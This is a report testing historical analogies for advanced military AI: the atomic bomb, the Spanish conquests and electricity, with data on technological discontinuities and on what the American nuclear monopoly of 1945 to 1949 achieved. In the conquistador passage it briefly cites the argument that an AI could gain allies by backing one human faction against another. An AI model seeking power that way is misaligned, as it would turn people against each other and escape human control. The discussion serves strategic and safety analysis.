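# Historical analogies for advanced military AI: the atomic bomb, the conquistadors and electricity

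## The comparisons in use and how to test them

Historical analogies for military AI compare its possible effect on war to that of an earlier weapon, technology or conquest. Writers on the future balance of power rely on them heavily because there has not yet been a war between a state with very advanced AI and a state without it, but they disagree about which analogy fits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI far beyond human ability would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The political scientist Michael Horowitz had judged AI "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon" in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If AI is like the bomb, a state that falls a year or two behind may lose everything at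 once. If it is more like electricity, it will spread gradually through supply, intelligence, factories and command, and much will depend on how well each military reorganises around it.

Horowitz and Aschenbrenner were writing about different kinds of AI. Horowitz, writing four years before ChatGPT's release, confined himself to narrow AI, which performs a limited set of tasks. His examples were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the image-recognition software that the Pentagon wanted for its drone video. He placed "super-intelligent" machines at the far end of a spectrum and left them aside, partly because experts disagreed about whether they would arrive soon or in hundreds of years, and partly because he expected narrow applications to matter most to militaries over the next two decades. Aschenbrenner's subject is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically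 every cognitive task. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Nick Bostrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence*. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". A reader could accept both opening statements by taking electricity as the guide to narrow AI and the bomb as the guide to superintelligence, but the two analogies conflict when they are applied to the same systems.

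This report uses "AI-risk writers" loosely for people concerned with catastrophe from very capable AI, among them Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It uses "defence analysts" just as loosely for scholars and officials who study military power and innovation, such as Horowitz. Neither group is a school of thought, and the more careful members of each concede something to the other. Aschenbrenner allows that unknown frictions could slow things down. Horowitz leaves open whether military AI will spread quickly to everyone or whether whoever develops it first will gain an advantage.

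### The basic terms

Decisive strategic advantage, the AI-risk writers' central term, comes from Bostrom. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online reading group on his chapter about it, where one participant quoted his definition, "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A state could have the means to crush any single enemy and still fall short of this. Aschenbrenner's phrase, "decisive military advantage", sounds milder, but he thinks superintelligence would let its owner destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the two terms are close in meaning. It also matters who holds the advantage. Grace remarked that the United States of 1945 was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to dominate by the same means.

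Defence analysts compare AI to a general-purpose technology, an economists' term for a technology that keeps improving, spreads to most sectors and needs complementary changes before it brings benefits. In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe give the steam engine, electricity and the computer as examples. They contrast these with narrower developments such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, on which most theories of military innovation are based. They argue that general-purpose technologies change military power in a distinctive way: broadly, after a delay, and partly by making the civilian economy more productive. They call this a general-purpose military transformation.

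Diffusion is the spread of a technology to other users, within a country or between countries. Horowitz argues that its speed depends on where the technology comes from. He expects many countries to catch up quickly if militaries can use much the same algorithms that private firms develop for shopping or farming, but the first mover to keep its advantage for longer if the important uses come out of closed military research.

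From here on, a lead means the calendar time by which one side reaches a capability before its rival. The literature uses the word more loosely. Aschenbrenner uses it for two different quantities, a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology and a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence. The first is the gap between two arsenals, measured in years of ordinary progress, and the second is how long one side has superintelligence to itself. His assumption that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade connects the two. At ten times the old pace, two or three calendar years would bring 20 or 30 years of progress instead of two or three.

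The last term is the fielding lag, the time between having a design or capability and having forces that can fight with it. Horowitz distinguishes technological innovation from military innovation, which he defines as a significant change in how a military organises itself and fights. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a base for planes that would spot for battleships. The Japanese and American navies transformed naval war by making it a mobile airfield.

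Lead and fielding lag combine by simple arithmetic. Suppose one side reaches a capability first, with a lead of *L* years, and needs *f*₁ years to field it, while its rival needs *f*₂ years. The leader then has usable forces to itself for

*L* + *f*₂ − *f*₁ years.

If both sides take equally long to field the capability, the lags cancel and the leader still gets its whole lead, only later. (This assumes that the rival does not use the delay to steal or copy the design, which would shorten *L*.) But if a leader with a two-year lead needs five years to field the capability and its rival needs three, the window is zero. So slow adoption by militaries does not by itself rule out a decisive lead, because the window depends on which side is slower.

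### How an analogy yields a prediction

An analogical argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* defines it, starts from accepted similarities between two systems and concludes that some further similarity exists. Such arguments are normally inductive: they lend their conclusions more or less support and never certainty. For the comparisons here the steps are these:

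1. A past case had features A and B.
2. It had outcome C.
3. A and B brought C about.
4. AI has A and B.
5. So expect C from AI.

For electricity, A might be usefulness in nearly every sector, B the need to rebuild factories and retrain people before the benefits arrive, and C a broad effect on military power that takes decades to appear. For the bomb, A might be an enormous jump in destructive power, B the lack of any defence against it, and C its sole owner's ability to dictate to everyone else.

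Such an argument can fail in three ways. The popular account of the past case may be embellished, and outcome C may never have happened. C may have happened for reasons other than A and B. Or AI may lack A or B.

Members of Grace's reading group raised two of these problems. One participant suggested that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, may have put world domination within reach. Another objected to the supposed outcome, doubting that the Soviet Union would have collapsed under the few bombs available. The first participant also proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a case of superior technology in few hands. The reply was an objection about the cause, that much of the Spaniards' success came from hostage-taking and disease. Someone added that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Some five years later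 Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find allies, by backing one human faction against another. If local allies were among the causes of the conquest, the remaining step is to ask whether AI could have them too, which his answer addresses.

Finding a break in the analogy removes a reason to expect C, but C could still happen, since AI might reach the same outcome by a route that no earlier technology took. Critics of a bad analogy tend to forget this, and its supporters forget step 3 about as often.

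People usually leave that step unstated. *Another Munich crisis* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, gives the example of the 1938 Munich agreement, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Opponents of territorial concessions by Ukraine invoke it against a settlement with Russia. In doing so, they assume that whatever drove events in 1938 is also present now and that the differences are unimportant, including that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. Those assumptions may be defensible, but defending them takes much more than saying "this is another Munich". The article also repeats advice from the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May to consider a wider range of cases, and it suggests asking what new evidence would make the analogy implausible. People who compare AI to the bomb or electricity seldom answer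 that question.

Governments have reasoned badly from historical analogies before. In *Analogies at War*, Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study why the United States intervened in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that analogies shaped the officials' thinking, although many scholars had suspected that leaders decide on other grounds and add the history afterwards. In his account, three analogies can explain the choices made: Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 battle in which Vietnamese forces beat the French. Khong uses cognitive psychology to explain why officials often reason badly from such cases. People choose a case that comes easily to mind and resembles the present on the surface, then discount whatever does not fit it.

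Andrew Mumford (2015) argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that since the attacks of September 2001 politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to justify policies they already wanted. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, he also says people favor cases they experienced first-hand, the event that marked their generation and the last war fought. To these he adds events so infamous that everybody knows roughly what they stand for. None of these reasons has much to do with whether the case resembles the present in its causes. Hiroshima and Cortés are famous because what happened was extreme, so a writer who draws on famous cases will find more sudden upsets than a fair sample of military technologies would contain. Similarly, scholars of general-purpose technologies treat electricity as the textbook example, so it is likely to show slow diffusion more clearly than most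 such technologies would.

Matthijs Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, catalogued 55 comparisons for AI, from "alien" to "autocomplete on steroids", and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what side effects it has. He did not claim to be exhaustive, and Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) sets newer taxonomies beside his. Nuclear weapons and electricity both appear under what AI is for. Maas notes that the nuclear comparison draws policymakers' attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, while the electrical one highlights use across sectors, industrial effects and who gets the gains. The conquistadors and HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, are not in his table, perhaps because they are comparisons for an event and most of his entries are for the technology.

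The choice of comparison can affect policy and public opinion. According to Maas, the American military's habit of calling the internet a "space", a domain of conflict like land or sea, contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command. He also reports a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing more than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the "virus" readers still preferred law and order. *Another Munich crisis* cites a study in which historical analogies changed public support for a foreign-policy action by about 7 per cent.

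Maas warns that an analogy can hide other analogies, miss a key trait of the technology or invent one, and keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms. He also says that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. That seems right for analogies used to direct attention, but it is too lenient for those used to forecast, which is how Aschenbrenner and Horowitz both use theirs.

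*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, raises a more sweeping objection, that modern deep learning is unlike any earlier technology and nobody understands it well enough for confident analogies. The warning against confidence is fair, but it is hard to do without history. "Militaries take years to absorb new equipment" and "a big enough technological gap wins wars" are both summaries of past cases, so a writer who relies on either has already used an analogy without saying which one. It is better to name the cases so that historians can object to them.

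### Five questions for every case

The same five questions go to each case, whichever side likes to cite it.

1. *How sudden was the gain?* A discontinuity is a jump in some technological measure, expressed as the years of progress at the earlier rate that it equals. If a measure had been growing by 1 per cent a year and then doubled at a stroke, the jump would be worth about 70 years. The choice of measure matters, because a weapon can leap ahead in raw power while its cost for a given amount of damage barely moves.

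2. *How large was the lead?* This needs two dates, and writers can stretch or shrink a lead by choosing them. Counting from one side's first test to the other side's first usable force gives a longer lead than counting from test to test.

3. *How fast did rivals copy it?* Horowitz's example is the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it and, together with barbed wire, produced the trench stalemate of the First World War when both did. Theft counts as copying, and Aschenbrenner expects China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories tighten their security. So does a cheap countermeasure, for practical purposes, even if the rival never builds the thing itself.

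4. *What else did the user need?* Possible answers include allies, trained crews, money, an industrial base and a new doctrine. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity holds that the financial and organisational demands of an innovation govern how fast it spreads and whom it helps. If a past winner needed five things and the new technology was one of them, an AI-equipped state may need the other four as well, unless AI can supply them.

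5. *What did the advantage achieve politically?* Destroying an army is one result. Getting a rival to give up territory, disarm or accept orders is another, and Bostrom's term requires something of that kind from every rival at once. A state may hold an overwhelming weapon and have too few of them, or be unwilling to use them, or find that its threats are not believed.

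## The atomic bomb: the case for a sudden, decisive weapon

Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in 1938, and from about 1939 most of them thought a bomb was plausible. The United States tested one on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later. People who compare AI to the atomic bomb have this sequence in mind: a scientific discovery, a secret and very expensive project, and within a few years a weapon that could destroy a city and that only one country had.

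The Brookings Institution estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 2014 dollars. Another estimate, quoted in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is about $26 billion. About 90 per cent of the money went into factories and the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) estimates the cost at roughly 1 per cent of American GDP in 1943, spread over a few years. She says that around half of it went to enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, and that other countries' later bomb projects were much cheaper. She guesses that the United States paid extra for speed.

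The bomb appeals as a comparison in large part because a government that sees a decisive weapon within reach may spend enough to get it years before normal research would deliver it. Rivals who watch only normal research will then be surprised. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, says the case for a sudden jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he estimates that the first bombs took about four years to make and another four to pull well ahead of conventional explosives, at a time when the economy took about 20 years to double. He thinks a four-year lead amounted to a decisive strategic advantage and a two-year lead probably would not have. He invited corrections to these figures, and readers disputed whether the actual American lead of about four years gave the United States nearly that much power.

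If military AI follows the pattern of the atomic bomb, we should expect little warning, because earlier systems would give almost no indication of what the next one could do. We should also expect a single winner to hold the capability alone for some years, and the first version to work at once, without a long series of weak prototypes that rivals could watch and copy. A run of AI systems from several countries, each modestly better than the last, would be evidence against all three predictions.

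### How big the jump was

AI Impacts tried to measure how abrupt the bomb was. As its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the researchers convert an advance into years of progress at the earlier average rate, then subtract the years that had passed since the last data point. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers count anything over ten years as moderate and anything over a hundred as large. They call a jump "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departs from an established trend.

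For explosives they used the relative effectiveness factor, the weight of TNT that makes the same explosion as one unit of the explosive. Gunpowder, around the year 800, scores about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the best explosive before the bomb, scores 1.85 in 1942. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, scores about 4,500. The calculation treats progress as exponential:

1. From 800 to 1942 the factor grew 3.7 times, which is 1.89 doublings in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 605 years.
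2. From 1942 to 1945 it grew about 2,430 times, which is 11.25 doublings.
3. At the old rate, 11.25 doublings would have taken about 6,800 years. The three years that actually passed hardly change the result.

AI Impacts rounds this to 7,000 years. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) illustrates the jump with tree stumps: a weight of explosive that could have blown up one stump in the year 800 could blow up three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

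The number of years is much less certain than the size of the leap. A straight line through the same points, instead of an exponential curve, would make the jump worth nearly four million years of progress, while an exponential curve without the gunpowder point gives something over 3,000. Measuring in years also makes a jump look larger when earlier progress was slow. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, which would make it a bigger surprise than the bomb, although it was less than twice the height of the previous record-holder. The case for calling the bomb exceptional rests on the factor of more than two thousand, which holds for any reasonable choice of curve.

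### Cost, aircraft and Tokyo

Explosives can also be measured by energy per dollar, which might matter more to a treasury than energy per kilogram. AI Impacts found no clear gain on that measure.

| Explosive | Approximate cost per ton of TNT equivalent, 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,400 |
| Atomic bombs built by 1946, production only | $16,800 |
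| The same bombs, with the cost of the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| 3,000 American warheads planned in 2013 | $400 |

The third row is based on the answer the pilot carrying Fat Man gave when an admiral asked him before take-off whether he knew what the bomb cost. He said about $25 million, which is $335 million in 2014 dollars, and the explosion was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. The fourth row divides $20 billion by nine bombs of that size. Neither row gives a precise comparison with TNT, because the price of a bomb covers the whole weapon and the price of TNT covers only the filling, which makes conventional bombs look too cheap. AI Impacts also had no long run of prices from which to calculate a trend. The evidence supports at most the claim that early atomic bombs were not dramatically cheaper than conventional bombs per unit of energy. Later ones were, if the planned price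 in the last row is roughly right, though some of those warheads may be refurbished old ones.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, asks what this might imply about technology in general. One theory is that people start a project as soon as it is worth the money, so no technology should be a tremendous bargain when it first arrives. The flat cost figures seem to fit this theory, but she rejects it as an explanation for nuclear weapons because nobody had considered building one earlier and decided it was too expensive. A few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it was impossible. She finds more support for the idea that progress is smooth on measures people care about, because people search hard for small improvements on them.

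But Grace herself doubts that the price of a ton of explosive is close enough to what mattered to governments at war. An atomic bomb needs one plane, while TNT with the same explosive power needs a great many, and planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. One of Christiano's readers went further and compared cost per ton of TNT to measuring an advanced AI by its operations per second. The reader proposed time per target instead. American bombers had needed whole campaigns to do what the atomic bombs did in single missions.

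The United States could already destroy Japanese cities when it got the atomic bomb, which at first only let it do so with a single aircraft. According to *Hitting Home*, an American military history, the B-29 bombers switched from precision raids by day to fire raids by night before they carried atomic bombs. The raid on Tokyo of 9 March 1945 killed 83,793 people and burned out 267,000 buildings, a quarter of the city's total. These figures come from Japanese records, as cited in a note to the online copy of the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The effects of the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Japan* (1947). According to the same note, conventional raids destroyed 64 Japanese cities in all. Christiano uses a round figure of 100,000 deaths for each atomic bomb, which is about the scale of the Tokyo raid, the worst of the fire raids.

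Christiano compared the cost of atomic bombing with that of firebombing. He started from an estimate that firebombing cost about £5,000, or perhaps $10,000, for each person killed. At that rate, it would have taken about $1 billion of firebombing to kill as many people as each atomic bomb did. He estimated that the wartime bombs were roughly competitive with firebombing even when the whole cost of the Manhattan Project was included, and that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100, atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper. The calculation is crude (he put a question mark after the exchange rate), but it measures destruction delivered to a target, which is closer to what an air force buys.

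Surprise also made the bomb look more effective in the first raids than it was. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, the bombing survey's public report, describes an almost complete surprise at Hiroshima. The bomb exploded at 8:15 a.m., 45 minutes after the all-clear from an earlier alert, and people had learned to ignore small groups of planes. Another of Christiano's readers argued that a single mission could cripple a city only because nobody was watching for one, and that slow, heavily loaded bombers might not have got through a determined defence. The bomb did reduce the number of missions needed per city, but only if the aircraft reached their targets.

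For AI, this is a reason not to infer too much from a measure that happens to change smoothly. Someone who tracked the price of explosives up to 1945 would have missed the change. The military equivalents of time per target might be the hours needed to break into a network or find a hidden missile launcher, and these could change suddenly while the price of computing and scores on standard tests followed their usual trends. The hours needed could also stay flat while test scores rose sharply.

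### How often technologies jump

To see how common such leaps are, AI Impacts studied 37 technological trends (38 according to its project page). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events in which progress on some measure jumped more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend. They are nuclear weapons, the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

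Of the trends studied, 32 per cent contained at least one jump of this kind. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because the researchers had collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly and chose trends where they expected to find jumps. The figure also counts a jump at any point in the period studied, which was fairly short for some trends and ran to thousands of years for others. For both reasons, it should not be read as a one-in-three chance that AI will jump. The average rate was about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years, but this is a poor guide to any modern decade, because most of the discontinuities came after 1800, when progress was faster and the records were better. The study does show that jumps worth a century or more of progress happen occasionally in quite different fields, so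 a forecast should not rule them out. On average, though, they accounted for only 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

Few of the ten gave anyone power over a rival. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from about 75 miles away, but its payload was small and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for about a month. The study counted only jumps in technical measures, which can happen without a jump in military power, so it gives no base rate for decisive weapons.

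One of its patterns would support the AI-risk writers if it held up. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. This would mean that a leap often starts a period of faster progress. Explosives fit the pattern. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, gives the best explosive of 1945 as 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, and that of 1960 as five million times. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

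### Whether AI has a threshold like the bomb's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has used nuclear weapons as an analogy for rapid progress in AI. Grace points out that his comparison is to the chain reaction inside a single pile of uranium, not to the history of explosives. Each fission releases neutrons that can split further atoms. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each one causes. If *k* is 0.9, a single fission leads to ten in all and the reaction dies out, but if *k* is 1.1, the hundredth generation contains nearly 14,000 fissions. Each addition of uranium to the pile raises *k* slightly, with little effect for a long time, until one more piece raises it past 1. The reaction then grows far faster than the people who assembled the pile can act.

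In the AI version, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible without extra human effort. While people do nearly all AI research, a better system speeds them up a little and the effect fades. If AI systems did the research themselves, *k* might pass 1, and progress would no longer be limited by the pace of human work. This is the main candidate for a threshold in AI, and it gives a mechanism for Good's intelligence explosion. Nothing guarantees that *k* would stay above 1, since the easy improvements might run out or a shortage of computer chips might delay experiments. A nuclear explosion also ends when the bomb blows itself apart, but usually only after it has released enough energy to cause great destruction.

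Grace objects that the chain reaction explains very little of the leap from TNT to Fat Man, since chemical explosives also work by chain reactions. The leap came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, which is on a very different scale. In her table, the most energetic chemical fuel, hydrogen, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the least energetic nuclear source, tritium, holds more than 580,000, with nothing in between. She sees no obvious counterpart to this gap in AI. She also does not think that the need for a minimum amount of uranium hid what would otherwise have been gradual progress. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first explosion, so even if bombs had grown steadily stronger throughout, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

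A few weeks later, in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, she put more weight on the threshold. She argued that an energetic source does not by itself make the first device powerful. The first jet-propelled cars to beat piston-engined ones were only slightly faster, and their lead grew later. The first atomic bombs might likewise have used their energy so badly that they barely matched TNT, but a chain reaction needs a critical mass to start at all, so she thought a feeble first bomb was more or less impossible. A commenter replied that weak nuclear weapons do exist, since poor-quality plutonium makes a bomb that fizzles and the American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another answered that the relevant measure was explosive power for a given weight, and that the question was whether a weak bomb would have been any easier to build in 1945. Fissile material was so scarce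 then that using it in a deliberately bad bomb would have made little sense.

Both features helped the bomb work at once. The energy gap made even an inefficient device very powerful, and the need for a critical mass ruled out most weak ones. AI seems to lack both features, since poor AI systems are easy to build and people have built many. An AI-risk writer can still argue that a self-improvement loop would open a gap between its owner and everyone else, even without a natural gap like the one in energy. That argument may be right, but the history of explosives does not support it. It needs evidence about AI research, such as how much of the work AI systems can do and how quickly the returns to that work shrink.

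*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* is a parable about whether anyone could have seen the atomic bomb coming from the outside. Two researchers of the late nineteenth century, a gradualist and a catastrophist, argue about whether explosives might suddenly become vastly stronger. The gradualist points to the trend so far, while the catastrophist points to the sun, which runs on something that nobody then understood. Human intelligence has the sun's role in the AI debate, as proof that something much more capable than existing machines is possible, though without a theory of how to get there or how abruptly. One commenter answered that the same reasoning would have led a Victorian to expect personal jetpacks and routine trips to Mars. Another noted that the sun gives off very little power for its size, so it was poor evidence for a sudden burst. The parable does show that a smooth trend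 is weak evidence when the underlying science is missing, but not which missing science will turn out to matter.

Another difference is that hardly anyone sought an atomic bomb before 1939, so a very large advance was still available, whereas companies and governments have pursued more capable AI for years. If people take up projects once they become worthwhile, most of the easy gains in AI should already have been made, and the remaining ones should come in smaller steps. This makes a surprise on the scale of 1945 less likely, but still possible, since even a large number of researchers can overlook something. Christiano, who argues that AI's rise will be fairly continuous, treats the bomb as an exception to his reasoning because the physics left so little room for intermediate steps. He later debated his case for a gradual rise at length with Yudkowsky.

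AI might have a shorter fielding lag than the bomb. One of Christiano's readers says that the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants and that the United States could not mass-produce bombs until after 1950. The reader rejects the whole analogy for that reason, because copying an AI is trivial once someone has written the code. Grace also lists the lack of factories among the reasons people give for expecting AI to advance abruptly. Copying is a little harder than this suggests, because each copy needs computers to run on. Others in the same discussion as Christiano's reader argued over whether an AI could do serious harm just by making electrons move, or would have to move atoms too. Military AI could do either. An AI that breaks into enemy networks might go from first test to first use in less than the three weeks the bomb took, while one that designs a better missile would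 still have to wait for a factory to build it.

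## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 achieved

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. That is about as long as the four-year lead that Christiano thought amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. Yet in those years the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for the control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. Perhaps the American arsenal was too small to dominate anyone. Perhaps nuclear weapons are bad at extracting concessions however many a country has, or perhaps the American government had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. An AI lead might share one of these weaknesses and not the others.

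### The arsenal

The official count of American weapons comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Some reference works give higher numbers, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists more than twice the official number for 1947 and 1948.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield, megatons | Weapons (Gartner) |
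|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The official series is probably better, since the department had access to the records, though it warned that it might revise the figures. On either count, the United States had few bombs until 1948. In early 1947 it probably had parts for about seven, none of them fully assembled. The Army Air Forces had asked in September 1945 for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the stockpile passed 123 only in 1949 and 466 in 1952.

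The bombs also needed aircraft. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, says that late in 1948 the Strategic Air Command had 60 bombers that could carry them. The bombers based at Roswell, New Mexico, would have needed five or six days to get ready, collect their weapons from another site and fly to a forward base. The website is a weak source, but its figures for bombs match the official ones.

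Military experts did not expect this force to stop a Soviet invasion. In a letter to Walter Marseille, Bertrand Russell (1948) wrote that professional strategists had told him neither air power nor atomic bombs could keep the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover. Russell added that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach, but he had no doubt that America would win in the end. On this view, the bomb might have won a long war, but only after the United States had lost the allies it most wanted to protect.

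Very few people knew how small the arsenal was. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, who had written most of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The secrecy may have made the arsenal more frightening abroad than its size justified. It also left most American politicians unable to judge how much they could demand.

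### What the Soviet Union did anyway

The United States first tried to trade its monopoly for an agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin could see that other countries would easily outvote him, and he refused. According to an article in American Scientist, some of the blame lies with Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan because Senate conservatives would trust him. Baruch's changes to the plan made it easier for the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to call it a "veiled monopoly" for the United States. The American government then saw no use in further talks on the subject. The monopoly did not secure an agreement, but Truman had not threatened to use the bomb if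 Stalin refused, so the episode is poor evidence of what a threat would have done.

The American monopoly did not stop Communist parties with Soviet backing from taking full control of one Eastern European country after another, ending with Czechoslovakia in February 1948. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of a book on nuclear coercion, states that Truman never threatened to drop the bomb to get Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, though he suggested in his memoirs that such a threat had made them leave.

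The Berlin blockade was the most direct challenge. In June 1948, less than three years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western half of the city, and the Western allies supplied it by air. *Tempting Fate*, Avey's study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, stresses that Moscow held out for nearly a year. However, the Soviet Union did not shoot down the transport planes, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what it wanted. The airlift's success adequately explains why it lifted the blockade. It may have spared the planes partly because of the bomb, or simply because it wanted to avoid war with the United States.

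### Do nuclear monopolists get their way?

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which stops a rival from doing something, from compellence, which makes it change what it is already doing. A decisive strategic advantage would require a great deal of compellence. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that compellent threats work best when the country making them could seize what is in dispute and would suffer little from carrying them out. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions poorly, because they are no use for occupying territory and a government that used them to win a dispute would face outrage abroad, possible sanctions and more countries seeking bombs of their own.

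Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this on 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and backed the demand with military force. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger had to use force. According to Perkovich's account of their later book, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and states without nuclear weapons 32 per cent. Against targets that had no nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. The book also covers 348 territorial disputes, in which nuclear and non-nuclear states won concessions at almost the same rate, 35 and 36 per cent.

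The samples are small. Nuclear states made only ten successful threats, and three of those are the withdrawal of Serbian heavy artillery from Sarajevo, which appears in the data set once for each of the three countries that demanded it. Most of the cases are also much later than 1949, and some were disputes over which hardly anyone would have expected a nuclear strike, such as Britain's demand that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands. It is hard to infer from these cases how a state would respond to a government that had recently destroyed two cities and was seriously threatening to destroy more.

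Avey lists several other scholars who think nuclear superiority benefits the states that have it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that American nuclear advantages helped the United States in the crises of the early Cold War. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states usually prevail over non-nuclear opponents, and quickly. Matthew Kroenig found that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win.

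Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Beardsley and Asal count a state as prevailing if it gains concessions or its opponent backs down, which can include successful deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only cases in which the target met a demand for change. A nuclear monopoly could therefore help a state keep what it has but do little to help it gain more. This fits the late 1940s fairly well, when the Western powers held West Berlin but the Soviet Union kept its gains in Eastern Europe.

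Avey argues that a state without the bomb will challenge a nuclear state when it thinks it can stay below the point at which its opponent would consider a nuclear strike worthwhile. A state with a powerful army has to be especially careful, because it poses a greater danger and so gives its opponent more reason to use the bomb. The Soviet Union had such an army in 1948, and it chose a blockade over an attack. If Avey is right, the monopoly limited the methods Stalin could safely use but did not make him give up his aims. This effect falls well short of dominance, but it would not show up as Soviet concessions.

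### Why there was no preventive war

The strongest use the United States could have made of its monopoly would have been to preserve it, by threatening to attack any country that tried to build a bomb and carrying out the threat if necessary. Quester (2000), in *Nuclear Monopoly*, asks why it did not. His list of people who favoured a preventive war begins with Bertrand Russell and includes Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and several American generals. In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the book, Blackwell says that few of them argued for it in public.

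In October 1945 Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation of states, which the Soviet Union would be pressed to join, rather than attack immediately. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to think, he believed war would be justified and a pretext easy to find. In 1947 he thought it highly probable that Moscow would accept international control of atomic energy if the rest of the world was ready to fight over it. But in May 1948 he told Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and that war would be "worth while" even if Western Europe were lost to civilisation for centuries, though he hoped that waiting might make it possible to defend Europe first.

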